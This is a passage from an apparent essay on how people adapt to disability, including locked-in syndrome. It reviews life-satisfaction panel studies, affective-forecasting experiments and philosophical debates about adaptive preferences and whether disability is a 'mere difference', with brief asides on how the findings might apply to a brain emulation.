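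The statistical method can also change the answer. Oswald and Powdthavee got their adaptation estimates of 30% and 50% from a fixed-effects analysis, which compares each person only with the same person in other years. When they ran a random-effects analysis, which also uses differences between people, the adaptation disappeared. The loss from severe disability was 0.96 points at onset and 1.06 after three years. The fixed-effects analysis seems more trustworthy because people who became disabled were already less satisfied than average beforehand, and comparing them with other people can wrongly attribute that earlier dissatisfaction to the disability. Oswald and Powdthavee suspect, but are not certain, that Lucas's result came from his method, which they consider closer to random effects.

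Their own estimates are not very stable either. When they kept only people who had answered in every year, their estimate of adaptation to severe disability rose from about 30% to more than 60%. However, they found no sign that becoming disabled, or being dissatisfied, made people more likely to drop out the following year, so selective dropout is less of a worry here than in the LIS surveys.

In Ta's analysis, adaptation counts as "full" when the remaining loss no longer differs significantly from zero, which can happen even if people still have a loss. By this rule, people who became disabled before 45 adapted fully after two to three years, although their estimated loss had only halved, from 0.14 points to about 0.07. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out either zero loss or a loss as large as the original.

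Ta's results also show how easily researchers can exaggerate recovery. In the whole sample, the loss of satisfaction was 0.099 points in the first year and 0.088 after three years or more, which is no real change. Ta then kept only the people whose satisfaction had fallen at onset, because only they had a loss to recover from. In this group, adaptation was about 35% when the fall was measured from the previous year's score and more than 80% when it was measured from the average of all earlier years.

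There is a sensible reason to select these people, but the selection would create apparent recovery even if nobody adapted. Suppose a woman's answers vary between 5 and 6 from year to year although nothing in her life has changed. If she answers 6 in the year before onset and 5 in the year of onset, she enters the selected group. When she next answers 6, she appears to have adapted. This is called regression to the mean. The selection also removes everyone whose satisfaction stayed the same or rose, and such observations outnumbered falls in Ta's data. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate of how far a typical disabled person recovers.

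Different parts of well-being may also recover at different speeds. Diener and colleagues cite a study by Silver in which people with spinal cord injuries reported strong negative emotions a week after the accident, but two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. Oswald and Powdthavee cite work by Riis and colleagues, who sampled the moods of people on kidney dialysis through the day and found them little different from those of healthy people. Both results suggest that experienced well-being (how people feel) could recover more fully than evaluated well-being (how they judge their lives). However, in Köhler and Vanhoutte's study, life satisfaction fell by 0.11 SD at onset, while depression scores worsened by 0.27 SD. It is therefore unclear which part is more resilient.

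Some apparent recovery may also come from people changing what they mean by a given score. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues that studies that ignore this may overestimate how much and how fast people adapt.

### A simple model of adaptation

A short formula makes it easier to compare these findings:

loss(t) = L∞ + (L0 − L∞) · exp(−t/τ)

Here t is the number of years since onset, and loss(t) is how far a person's well-being is then below its level before onset. L0 is the loss at onset, and L∞ is the loss that never goes away. The speed of adaptation depends on τ (tau), the number of years it takes for about 63% of the recoverable loss to go away. The share of the original loss that the person eventually regains is 1 − L∞/L0.

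Oswald and Powdthavee's figures for severe disability show partial adaptation, with an initial loss (L0) of 0.60 points and a lasting loss (L∞) of 0.41. They did not estimate τ, but if it is one year, the loss after a year is 0.41 + 0.19 × 0.37, or 0.48 points. The loss soon settles at about 0.41, which means the person regains 32% of what they lost.

In a case of near-full adaptation, someone with the same initial loss adapts slowly but much further, with L∞ = 0.05 and τ = 4 years. After a year the loss is 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.78, again 0.48 points. This person will eventually regain 92% of the initial loss.

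| Years since onset | Loss with partial adaptation | Loss with near-full adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

These two people would be indistinguishable in a one-year study, and even after three years the difference between them is small compared with the usual noise in survey answers. Short studies therefore cannot rule out slow adaptation.

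People also lose life satisfaction while they are slowly adapting. Without adaptation, a loss of 0.60 points lasting twelve years adds up to 7.2 point-years, where one point-year is one point of life satisfaction lost for one year. Partial adaptation reduces the total to about 5.1, and near-full adaptation to about 2.7. So even someone who ends up almost as satisfied as before loses more than a third as much as someone who never adapts.

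People do not follow the curve exactly. In Ta's whole sample, the average loss grew slightly in the second year before easing. The formula also leaves out the new losses that a worsening illness keeps adding. A bigger problem is that an average can fit no one in the group. If half of a group adapted completely and the other half did not adapt at all, the group would show 50% adaptation. Diener and colleagues found that people differ widely in how they respond to the same event, and Ta cites work by Boyce and Wood suggesting that personality before a disability affects how well people adapt.

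### Fading feelings and changed ideals

The formula describes how fast a loss shrinks but does not explain why. One explanation is that emotions adjust automatically, much as the eye adjusts to a dark room. Diener and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because an automatic process should work in much the same way in everyone.

Other theories give attention a larger role. Kahneman and Thaler propose that a new condition matters less once it is no longer novel and people stop thinking about it. Wilson and Gilbert add that people try to make sense of what has happened to them, and that whatever they cannot explain keeps drawing their attention. On either theory, someone who uses a wheelchair may spend most of the day thinking about work, lunch and the neighbours. Diener and colleagues noted in 2006 that nobody had tested these theories rigorously.

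People may also change what they want from life, and comparisons between people born with a disability and people who acquired one give some evidence of this. In *The Role of Disability Self-Concept in Adaptation to Congenital or Acquired Disability*, Bogart (2014) surveyed 226 people with mobility disabilities and found that those born with the disability were more satisfied with their lives than those who acquired it later. According to Replication Index, the time of onset predicted satisfaction, but the duration of the disability did not. Even people who had lived with an acquired disability for decades were less satisfied than those who had it from birth.

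The gap persisted through those decades, which suggests that adaptation is more than a feeling fading with exposure. Replication Index suggests that the difference lies in people's ideals. Someone who has never walked forms their idea of a good life with the disability already in it, whereas someone who loses the use of their legs at 40 has to revise an idea that may include hiking, dancing and a job on a building site, and may never quite finish.

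Bogart's other results fit this explanation. Part of the difference in satisfaction was associated with how far people saw disability as a positive part of who they were (their disability identity) and how confident they were in managing it. General self-esteem did not account for the difference.

The argument about duration is weaker than it looks, though. In the model above, a loss stops shrinking once it nears L∞. If people with acquired disabilities had all reached that level within a few years, another 20 years would make no difference, even if their feelings had faded in the ordinary way. Bogart also surveyed people only once, and people who are satisfied for other reasons may find it easier to see their disability positively. Conditions present from birth may differ medically from those acquired later, and time may matter more in some conditions, as some of the LIS surveys suggested.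 Changed ideals best explain the gap between the two groups, but they may not be the only cause of adaptation.

A limited emulation copied from an adult would be more like people who acquired their disability than people born with one. It would remember walking, talking and having a body, and it would have formed its ideals during that time.

### What people adapt to poorly

Chronic pain draws attention to itself, so if the attention theories are right, people should find it much harder to get used to than a stable loss of movement. This is plausible, but the panel studies have not shown it, because they can't separate people in pain from the rest. Oswald and Powdthavee sorted people by the severity of their disability, and Ta sorted them by whether it was physical or mental.

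A worsening illness poses a different problem, because a person may have just adjusted to one loss when the next arrives. Replication Index argues that this makes adaptation unlikely in progressive multiple sclerosis. In *Life Satisfaction and Adaptation in Persons with Parkinson's Disease*, Rosengren, Forsberg and colleagues (2021) interviewed 13 people who had had Parkinson's for an average of 3.4 years and found two distinct groups, both still adapting. But people can have a good life even as their illness worsens. ALS gets steadily worse, yet most of the locked-in Polish patients with it rated their lives positively.

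Mental disability seems particularly hard to adapt to. Ta counted people as mentally disabled if they had a long-standing condition and got less done because of emotional problems. Their satisfaction fell by 0.28 points at onset, nearly twice the fall for physical disability. The loss grew to 0.39 points in the second year and was still 0.29 after three years or more. If the condition affects mood, it may damage the process by which people adapt.

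Some of the lasting harm may also come from losing work. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness* describes Lucas's finding that, on average, people returned to their earlier happiness within a couple of years of marrying and mostly recovered from losing a spouse in about seven years, but did not fully recover from losing a job. According to Replication Index, satisfaction stays low during unemployment and rises when people find work again. Oswald and Powdthavee counted only people who were out of work as disabled, so the remaining loss of 0.41 points they found may partly reflect being out of work.

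The least encouraging long-term figures come from an Australian study of more than 3,700 people between 2011 and 2021, summarised in Griffith University's *How quality of life changes over time for Australians with disability* (2024). About 33% had a consistently high quality of life and 36.5% had a consistently low one. Another 19% started with moderate scores and improved, while 12% got worse. People with psychosocial disabilities, such as mental health conditions, were the most likely to be in the low group. The researchers concluded that the disability paradox did not hold, because people with milder disabilities and more money had better scores.

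That conclusion goes too far. The study used the SF-6D, a score for physical and mental health, and people whose disability limits what they can do will tend to score low on it however they feel about their lives. The paradox also allows for severely disabled people to be worse off than mildly disabled people, as long as both are better off than outsiders expect. The Australian figures still count against the idea that disabled people's circumstances generally improve with time, since the low-scoring group was the largest and its scores mostly stayed the same.

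The panels can't directly show how far people adapt to LIS, which is so rare that a panel of 10,000 adults would probably include nobody with it. More paralysis does not always mean less adaptation. Replication Index reports that after spinal cord injury, people with paralysis in all four limbs are about as satisfied as people with paralysis only in the legs, and that having enough money and feeling healthy predict satisfaction better than the extent of paralysis does. Oswald and Powdthavee's estimate of adaptation is lower for severe disability, but extending that trend from people who cannot climb stairs to people who can only blink would be a guess.

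## Why do outsiders and the people concerned judge the same lives so differently?

Emergency staff, who treat people soon after a spinal cord injury, expect life with one to be much worse than survivors report. *Quality of life following spinal cord injury* (1994) describes a survey in which 153 nurses, technicians and doctors at three trauma centres imagined having a severe injury themselves. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, and 17% expected an average or better quality of life. Among 128 people who had survived an injury high in the spinal cord, which usually affects the arms as well as the legs, 92% were glad to be alive and 86% rated their quality of life as average or better.

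These expectations could affect patients' care. Forty-one percent of the staff thought resuscitation efforts after severe injuries were too aggressive, and 28% thought future quality of life should influence which treatments patients get. Gerhart and Corbet, discussing the survey, report that 45% of the staff would want only pain relief if they were injured, and 22% would want every intervention needed to keep them alive.

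The two groups differ by 74 percentage points on being glad to be alive, but the staff's error may be smaller. The researchers took the survivors' ratings from earlier work, which could not include anyone who had died. Survivors may also have taken "average" to mean average for someone with their injury, though that would not explain their answers about being glad to be alive, which involve no such comparison.

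A gap like this can therefore have several causes at once. Outsiders may predict badly, the two groups may use the same words or numbers for different feelings, and the people who answer may not be typical.

### Splitting one gap into its parts

The survey of emergency staff cannot separate these causes, but *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) has enough data on 49 patients with kidney failure to make a rough attempt. The patients had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years and spent about three hours on it three times a week. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education.

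For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, usually once in each 90-minute stretch of the day. At each beep they rated the mood they had just been in, from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Each person gave about 40 ratings. Because people recorded their moods at each beep, the averages measure experienced well-being without relying on anyone's memory of the week.

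The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to reliably detect a difference much below 0.23. The healthy people also read a description of life on dialysis and estimated how they would feel as patients. Their estimates averaged −0.38, which means they expected to be in a bad mood on balance, whereas the patients were in a good one.

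The gap between the patients' measured mood and the outsiders' prediction is 0.70 − (−0.38), or 1.08 points. It can be written as a sum:

gap = selection + understatement + recalibration + misprediction

Four things can contribute to the gap between how outsiders and patients rate patients' lives. Selection widens the gap if the patients who took part were unusually cheerful. Understatement widens it if healthy people describe all moods, including their own, as worse than they are. Recalibration widens it if patients give higher scores than healthy people would give to the same feelings. The rest of the gap is misprediction, which means that outsiders are wrong about how patients feel.

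Selection seems to have contributed almost nothing. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, but about 100 of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire about their typical mood, and they averaged 0.74. The fairest comparison is with the participants' own estimate of a typical week, which was 0.78. (This checks only for differences between patients who agreed and patients who refused. Nobody could ask those who had died or given up dialysis.)

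The healthy people's tendency to understate their own mood explains a small part of the gap. Before the week began, they estimated their typical mood at 0.16 points below what the computer then recorded. Afterwards, they remembered the week as 0.23 points worse than it had been. If they understated an imagined mood by as much, this accounts for 0.16 to 0.23 points of the gap.

| Part of the gap | Points | Share of 1.08 |
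|---|---|---|
| Selection | close to 0 | close to 0% |
| Understatement by healthy people | 0.16 to 0.23 | 15% to 21% |
| Misprediction and recalibration together | 0.85 to 0.92 | 79% to 85% |

The study did not measure recalibration, and Riis and colleagues say that they cannot rule it out. But it would have to be very large to explain the whole gap in the last row. The moods that patients rated as pleasant, at 0.70 on average, would have to be ones that a healthy person would rate as slightly unpleasant, at about −0.2. If recalibration were a more believable 0.3 points, misprediction would still explain more than half of the gap.

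People who become disabled also tend to be less satisfied with their lives beforehand than other people, which can hide part of the outsiders' error. In the British panel that Oswald and Powdthavee analysed, 200 people who were about to become disabled rated their life satisfaction at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.3 among people who never reported a disability. An outsider who imagines becoming disabled therefore usually starts from a higher level than people who do become disabled, and would end up more satisfied than they are after an equal loss. Riis and colleagues had no measure of their patients' mood before kidney failure, so they could not correct for this.

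The dialysis result may also be weaker evidence of adaptation than it first appears. The patients rated their health much worse than the healthy people rated theirs, but when beeped, they reported no more tiredness and not significantly more pain. Dialysis leaves most of the week free, and many patients can work and exercise. Some may have needed little adaptation to be in a good mood, because most of their moments were fairly ordinary, whereas someone with LIS would be paralysed at every beep.

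More than a decade after the study by Riis and colleagues, Henry et al. knew of only one other published study that had sampled dialysis patients' experiences through the day.

### Thinking only about what would change

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings affective forecasting. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe a common error called the impact bias: people overestimate how strongly an event will affect them and for how long. One cause is that people think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. A football fan predicting how a big win will feel thinks about the game and forgets the deadlines at work.

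*Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) describes a closely related error called the focusing illusion, in which people judging a whole life give too much weight to whichever part they are thinking about. Someone asked to imagine life with paraplegia thinks about the paralysis, but a person who has had paraplegia for years may rarely think about it.

They tested the idea on 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction on a scale from −5 to +5, and others rated how satisfied a student like them would be at one of the other universities. Students in the two regions were almost equally satisfied with life overall, differing by 0.01 points, but students in both regions expected Californians to be about 0.6 points more satisfied.

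The students were right that Californians liked their weather more, but wrongly supposed that this would make much difference to their satisfaction with life as a whole. When Schkade and Kahneman adjusted for how satisfied the students expected people to be with the winter weather, the predicted Californian advantage in overall satisfaction disappeared. This fits the focusing illusion but is not conclusive. Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge that students who believed life was better in California may have rated everything about it more highly.

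They also describe an experiment by other researchers that shows how strongly attention can affect people's judgments of their own lives. College students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first.

There is less evidence about disability itself. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often people with paraplegia would be in good and bad moods. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia expected more bad moods than good ones, by 43% to 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative expected more good moods than bad ones, by 53% to 20%. Familiarity probably corrects some mistakes, but Schkade and Kahneman could not assign students to have paraplegic friends, and people may hide their bad moods from their friends.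 Familiarity also does not correct every mistake, since the Polish carers of people with LIS still overestimated how depressed the patients were.

The focusing illusion may explain only a small part of why outsiders misjudge life with a disability. The 0.6-point error in the California study was about 0.3 standard deviations, whereas healthy people in the dialysis study underestimated the patients' mood by 1.7 standard deviations. A smaller error is to be expected in the California study, since moving to another state is a much smaller change than kidney failure. But Riis and colleagues also cite two studies, by Ubel and colleagues (2001) and Baron and colleagues (2003), as evidence that the focusing illusion does not explain outsiders' low estimates.

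The illusion could apply to a brain emulation only up to a point. Outsiders who concentrate on what someone with paraplegia has lost are mistaken because they ignore the rest of that person's life, such as having lunch and hearing about the neighbours. An emulation connected to the world by a single text channel might have little except its own thoughts to distract it from what was missing, so an outsider who concentrated on the missing things would be making less of a mistake.

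### Forgetting how well one copes

People also underestimate their own ability to recover from bad events. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) use the term "psychological immune system" for the ways in which people excuse, reinterpret and play down their misfortunes. A man whose wife leaves him may persuade himself that he never really loved her. These responses work best when people don't notice them, so people tend to leave them out when predicting how long they will be unhappy.

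In one of their studies, 194 students who had never had a romantic breakup predicted that their happiness two months after one would average 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. The 36 students who had broken up with someone in the past two months averaged 5.42, which made them about as happy as the first group currently was. However, some of the 36 had presumably ended the relationship themselves, while those making predictions may have pictured being left.

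Gilbert and colleagues therefore studied academics who had been refused tenure, a permanent post that almost every candidate wants. Current assistant professors predicted an average happiness of 3.42 over the first five years after a refusal. Academics who had been refused tenure in the past five years reported an average of 4.71. As with breakups, people predicted less happiness than those who had been through the event reported, but only seven people were in the recently refused group.

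Both studies compared one group's predictions with another group's experience, and neither shows that neglect of coping caused the error. A laboratory experiment addressed both problems. Female students answered questions into a microphone to apply for a $25 job testing products. Half believed that one business student would decide, using questions that had little to do with the job. The other half believed that three business students would decide, using clearly relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three agreed. Every applicant then received a rejection letter.

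A rejection by one poorly informed student is easier to explain away, but the applicants did not take this into account. Those who made predictions expected to be about two points less happy on a ten-point scale ten minutes after a rejection, whichever procedure they faced. But ten minutes after the unfair rejection, their average happiness had returned to its starting level, while after the fair one it was still 1.26 points lower.

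This is good evidence that people exaggerate how bad they will feel, but weaker evidence about why. The test of whether the fairness of the decision changed experiences over time in a way that predictions missed was not significant (p = 0.18). The experiment also lasted only minutes and involved a trivial loss. People can dismiss a decision made by one ignorant student, but they can't dismiss a severed spinal cord in the same way, and coping with paralysis probably depends more on finding things that are still worth doing.

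Predictions about good events help separate the two explanations. The focusing illusion should make people exaggerate the effects of good events as well as bad ones, whereas forgetting how well they cope should affect only their predictions about bad events. Single students correctly predicted how happy they would be after six months in a relationship, which favours the coping explanation. But academics who had recently received tenure were less happy than their junior colleagues expected to be after getting it, which favours focusing, so both errors probably occur.

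### Imagining the day of the loss

Schkade and Kahneman suggest that people asked what it is like to be paraplegic imagine becoming paraplegic. The first weeks after an accident are probably the worst, so anyone who takes them as typical will predict far too much misery for the following decades. Gilbert and colleagues describe a related process in which people imagine their immediate reaction and then adjust too little for the passage of time. Emergency staff may be especially prone to this because they see patients at the beginning and may never meet them again.

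Telling outsiders that time has passed does not seem enough to correct them. Riis and colleagues told 42 of their 49 healthy participants to imagine having already been on dialysis for at least a year, and those 42 still predicted an average mood of −0.35.

Asking outsiders to think about adaptation can raise their estimates of quality of life with a disability. In *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) gave people without disabilities two kinds of exercise. One directed their attention to the parts of life that paraplegia would leave unchanged, and it did not raise their estimates of quality of life with paraplegia. The other had them think about how people's feelings after a bad event change over time, and their estimates rose. This suggests that outsiders know something about adaptation but don't use it unless prompted.

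A higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate, though. People can guess from the exercise which answer the researchers are looking for, and they might give higher estimates even for a condition to which hardly anyone adapts. Thinking about adaptation corrects a forecast only if people do adapt, and in the panel studies adaptation was often partial.

### Whether the same score means the same thing

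The people concerned could also be responsible for part of the gap, through response shift. Researchers distinguish three forms of it.

- **Recalibration** is a change of standard. A woman who used to call an ordinary day a 6 out of 10 may now call the same sort of day an 8, because she has known much worse ones.
- **Reprioritisation** is a change in what matters most. She may come to care more about her friends and less about her career.
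- **Reconceptualisation** is a change in what she takes quality of life, or some part of it, to be. Independence may once have meant dressing herself and now mean deciding what she wears.

Only recalibration makes her score misleading as a measure of how she feels. If she now cares more about her friends, and they are still there, her life may really be going better by her own standards than it was just after her injury. An outsider who rates her life lower because she lost her career is applying priorities she no longer has. Some philosophers would say those priorities still matter, but they would be disagreeing about welfare rather than finding a fault in the scale.

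Recalibration certainly occurs. Graham cites research in which people rated their health against others of about their own age, and in which people answered differently when they knew researchers were surveying them as patients. A 75-year-old and a 25-year-old might therefore both report good health even if the older one can barely climb the stairs.

Patients and outsiders might rate the same life differently because each group has its own idea of what "good" means. If this difference, called recalibration, explained the gap, defining the points on the scale more clearly should narrow it. Riis and colleagues report that Baron and colleagues instead found a larger gap on scales with well-defined points. Lacey and colleagues found that the gap persisted on scales that recalibration should not affect. Graham reasonably concludes that recalibration cannot be the main cause.

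Recalibration could still be a smaller cause of the gap despite these tests. It could also explain much of people's apparent recovery over the years even if it explains little of the gap with outsiders, because the gap is often much larger. A 0.2-point shift would account for less than a fifth of the 1.08-point gap in the dialysis study, but it could produce all of the apparent recovery from severe disability in the British panel.

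Patients might also make their lives sound better than they are. They may not want to seem like complainers to the people who look after them, or their best moments may stand out when they sum up a mostly dreary week. The dialysis patients showed no sign of either. They remembered their average mood for the week as 0.70, the same average the computer had recorded.

A later study, *Unraveling fatigue in hemodialysis patients* (2020), compared dialysis patients' answers to ordinary questionnaires with reports they gave during daily life. The two were fairly closely correlated (0.66 for fatigue and 0.77 for mood), but the researchers concluded that questionnaires about the past may even overstate how tired patients feel at the time. This is further evidence against the idea that patients generally gloss over their difficulties, although fatigue is only one symptom and not a measure of happiness.

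### People who have known both conditions

*Misremembering colostomies?* (2006) tested whether people who have lived both with and without a disability are the ideal judges of life with it. The researchers surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 patients who had had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse the operation, and had done so for 100 of the patients.

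The survey used the time trade-off method, which measures how much of their remaining life people would give up to avoid a condition. A person who considers ten years with a colostomy as good as eight years without one values life with a colostomy at 0.8. Former patients gave much lower values than current patients did, and their values were close to those of the public, most of whom had presumably never had the operation.

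The researchers suggest that former patients misremembered their lives with a colostomy. They may have reconstructed those lives from the widely shared belief that a colostomy must be awful. Other research gives reason to distrust memories of past health. In GVSU's *When assessing our own health over time, memory complicates perception*, the psychologist Michael Wolfe advises medical staff to be cautious about patients' accounts of how their health has changed.

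Former patients may have rated life with a colostomy lower for reasons other than faulty memory. A patient who expects to be rid of a colostomy in a few months has less reason to get used to it than someone who will have it for life, so the former patients may really have had a worse time. The two groups also faced different choices, because current patients had to consider giving up years of the life they were living, while former patients were valuing a life they had left behind. Former patients may even have been right, and current patients may have lowered their standards. The survey shows that past experience does not reliably bring people's judgments into line with those of current patients, but it cannot show which group is right.

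Current patients may also misjudge life without their condition. The dialysis patients estimated that their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, but the healthy people's measured average was 0.83. The study therefore gives three estimates of how much kidney failure lowers a person's mood.

| Source of the estimate | Mood when healthy | Mood on dialysis | Difference |
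|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements through the week | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Patients' own estimates | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Healthy people's estimates | 0.67 | −0.38 | 1.05 |

Riis and colleagues suggest that patients picture the joy of being cured and assume it would last, much as outsiders picture the shock of falling ill. The patients could still be right about themselves, because nobody had measured their mood when they were healthy. But if they were wrong, people can adapt to a condition without realising it. People who live with a disability would then be reliable about how they feel now, but much less reliable about how they would have felt without it.

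### Whether there is a paradox at all

Koch objects that good reports from disabled people are paradoxical only to someone who already assumes that disability makes life bad. If so, the puzzle is why 82% of the emergency staff did not expect to be glad to be alive.

The objection is right that outsiders' predictions are what need explaining. Researchers who start by asking why disabled people rate their lives so highly will look for faults in those ratings, such as denial or lowered standards. But the forecasting experiments found many faults in people's predictions, including predictions of how breakups and Californian weather affect happiness, which have nothing to do with disability.

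But the assumption that disability makes life bad is different from the assumption that it usually makes life worse than it was. For many people, the evidence counts against the first and supports the second. In the panel studies, life satisfaction fell when people became disabled and often did not fully recover. Outsiders who expect a loss are therefore often right, but they misjudge its size or how long it will last.

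The objection also gives no reason to doubt disabled people who say that their lives are bad. At least nine people in Bruno's survey rated their lives with LIS at −4 or −5, and an outsider who predicted misery for them would have been right.

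## Can a person be content and still be badly off?

Suppose someone with LIS sincerely and accurately reports having a good life. Claire, an invented example, taught geography and went hiking at weekends until a stroke locked her in at 41. Ten years later she lives at home, spells out words by blinking, listens to radio plays and argues about politics with her sister. She rates her life at +3 on the ACSA. A week of mood recordings would show that she is fairly cheerful most of the time, and scale recalibration has not inflated her answers. She has stopped wanting to hike and seldom thinks about it.

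Philosophers could accept all of this and still disagree about how well off Claire is, because they disagree about what makes a life go well.

### One life under three theories

According to hedonism, Claire is doing well because her life feels good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains that someone who gets used to an unpleasant experience may feel less pain or more pleasure, which a hedonist counts as an improvement in welfare. On this view, adaptation made Claire better off, and it doesn't matter that she got used to paralysis instead of recovering from it.

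According to desire theories, the answer depends on which desires count. Claire used to want to walk across the Pyrenees. Now she wants her sister to visit on Sundays, and her sister does. If only her present desires count, she is doing well. But some desire theorists count the desires a person would have under ideal conditions, such as full information and clear thinking. An idealised Claire might want to hike again, or she might be just as happy with the radio. So two desire theorists could agree about what she actually wants and still disagree about her welfare.

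According to objective-list theories, some kinds of adaptation help Claire much more than others. Learning to spell by blinking gave her back conversation and friendship, which improves her life on almost any list. Getting used to lying still, or giving up on the textbook she meant to write, improves her life only if contentment is itself on the list.

How well Claire does also depends on how the philosopher words the list. Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities she thinks people need to flourish. Her early lists included the use of all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. Since about 2000 she has asked only for the ability to use the senses, in any combination. Nussbaum's list also includes mobility. If that means moving one's own body, Claire lacks it, but if it means getting to where one wants to go, a wheelchair and someone to push it may be enough. Nobody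 has found a principled way to decide how broadly to describe such goods, so a verdict that Claire is objectively badly off may come partly from the wording.

The bioethicist Dan Brock argued that serious disabilities deprive even satisfied people of valuable activities and some control over their lives. Campbell, Nyholm and Walter replied in 2021 that prominent forms of impairment are in principle compatible with achievement, happiness, knowledge and rewarding relationships. LIS gives some support to both sides. The Spanish accountant wrote two books, but few people with LIS are likely to have the help, equipment and stamina to do the same.

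People with disabilities often describe what they do as well as how they feel, which gives objective-list theorists useful evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed at 42 and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20 minutes. She ran a psychotherapy practice, served on several boards, travelled and showed her artwork. Like anyone, she may have picked out the best parts of her life, but lowered expectations cannot explain the fact that she ran a practice.

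### The fox and the grapes

The case against relying on Claire's contentment draws on Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce the idea of adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to restricted options. Elster thought the fox's new preference was suspect because he had formed it unreflectively, in response to finding that he could not have the grapes. Nussbaum instead objects to what the fox now prefers, because going without the grapes is the worse option.

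The economist Amartya Sen argued similarly against subjective theories of welfare. These theories imply that people with severe disabilities could be about as well off as anyone else if they were satisfied enough, which Sen found very implausible.

Applied to Claire, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The stroke took away most of Claire's options.
2. Her wants then changed to fit the options that were left.
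3. They would have changed in much the same way however poor those options were.
4. So her contentment is weak evidence that her life is going well.

The argument depends mainly on its third step, which is an empirical claim. If people became content whatever happened to them, their contentment would not be evidence about their circumstances. This might be true of a mind designed to be content, but it is not true of people with LIS. More than a quarter of Bruno's respondents were unhappy, and those who had recovered some speech were more likely to be happy. In the panel studies, people adapted poorly to losing a job and to mental disability. Claire's +3 is therefore some evidence that her circumstances suit her, since she might well have given a much lower score if they did not.

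Claire's score is poor evidence about some parts of her life, though. In Bruno's survey, happiness was only weakly related to physical ability apart from speech, so we can't tell from her score how much she can move. If an objective-list theorist thinks movement matters in itself, her contentment is weak evidence that she has enough of it.

### Barnes's reply

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejected this use of adaptive preferences in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and again in *The Minority Body* (2016). She objects in part that people apply the argument to disability but not to other changes that alter what someone wants. New parents stop wanting to go out every night, and emigrants stop missing the food they grew up with, but hardly anyone concludes that they are deceived about their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about moving abroad,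 changing marital status and having children, and says that any test for adaptive preferences should apply equally to all of them.

Barnes also argues that this reasoning is circular. On Nussbaum's account, a preference is adaptive when it is for something worse. Critics can dismiss Claire's contentment on these grounds only if they already know that life with LIS is worse, but her testimony was supposed to help answer that question. They therefore need independent evidence that she is badly off.

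This second complaint is weaker against Elster's version, which concerns how a preference arose and does not assume that the remaining options are bad. But his version is hard to apply to Claire, because the fox changed his mind without thinking, whereas someone locked in for ten years has had plenty of time to reflect on what she wants.

Barnes (2016) adds a historical argument in a later paper, *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*. Majorities have often dismissed what marginalised groups said about their own lives, such as gay people in the 1950s and transgender people in the 1980s. The majorities were often wrong, and their mistakes hurt people who were already vulnerable. Barnes accepts that disabled people can be mistaken, but thinks anyone who says they are systematically mistaken needs very good reasons.

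Disabled people's own reports give critics some of the independent evidence that Barnes asks for. The evidence of lasting losses in the panel studies comes entirely from disabled people's own answers, and some people with LIS rate their lives near the bottom of the scale. Anyone who takes Claire's +3 seriously should take these reports just as seriously.

### Disability as mere difference

Barnes holds that disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it makes a person different from most people but does not by itself make them worse off. She compares it with features such as sexuality, which can bring serious disadvantages in a hostile society without being bad in themselves. The rival "bad-difference" view is that disabled people would still be worse off even if nobody treated them badly.

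*The Minority Body* defines a feature as neutral for someone's well-being if they would be equally well off without it, in a possible world otherwise as much like the real one as possible. Shepherd (2018), in *Disabilities and wellbeing*, considers this too precise and would also count small differences as neutral. He compares a well-loved Chicago fireman who has seven children with a wealthy and famous actress in nineteenth-century Paris. It would be reasonable to prefer either life, even if one were marginally better.

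Barnes's mere-difference view covers only physical disability. She accepts that disability is sometimes a disadvantage, that it may tend to make people's lives worse as society is now, and that some conditions may be bad in themselves. She also thinks that a disability can be good, bad or indifferent for someone, depending on what it is combined with. Her view therefore does not imply that LIS is harmless.

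Shepherd accepts the mere-difference view for blindness, deafness and some mobility impairments, but argues that LIS is a bad difference because it takes away too much "control over one's situation". By this he means the capacities that let people seek out good experiences, avoid bad ones, direct their own thoughts and act on the world. Carers and technology can supply some of this control, so he accepts that people with LIS can live very well with the right support, and that LIS might even be a mere difference in an ideal society.

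Shepherd's evidence comes from Bruno's survey, which linked happiness to speech, mobility and recreation. This fits his theory, but unhappiness can also make people feel less in control. He also cites Rousseau's survey as evidence that electronic communication devices helped, but users' ratings do not support this.

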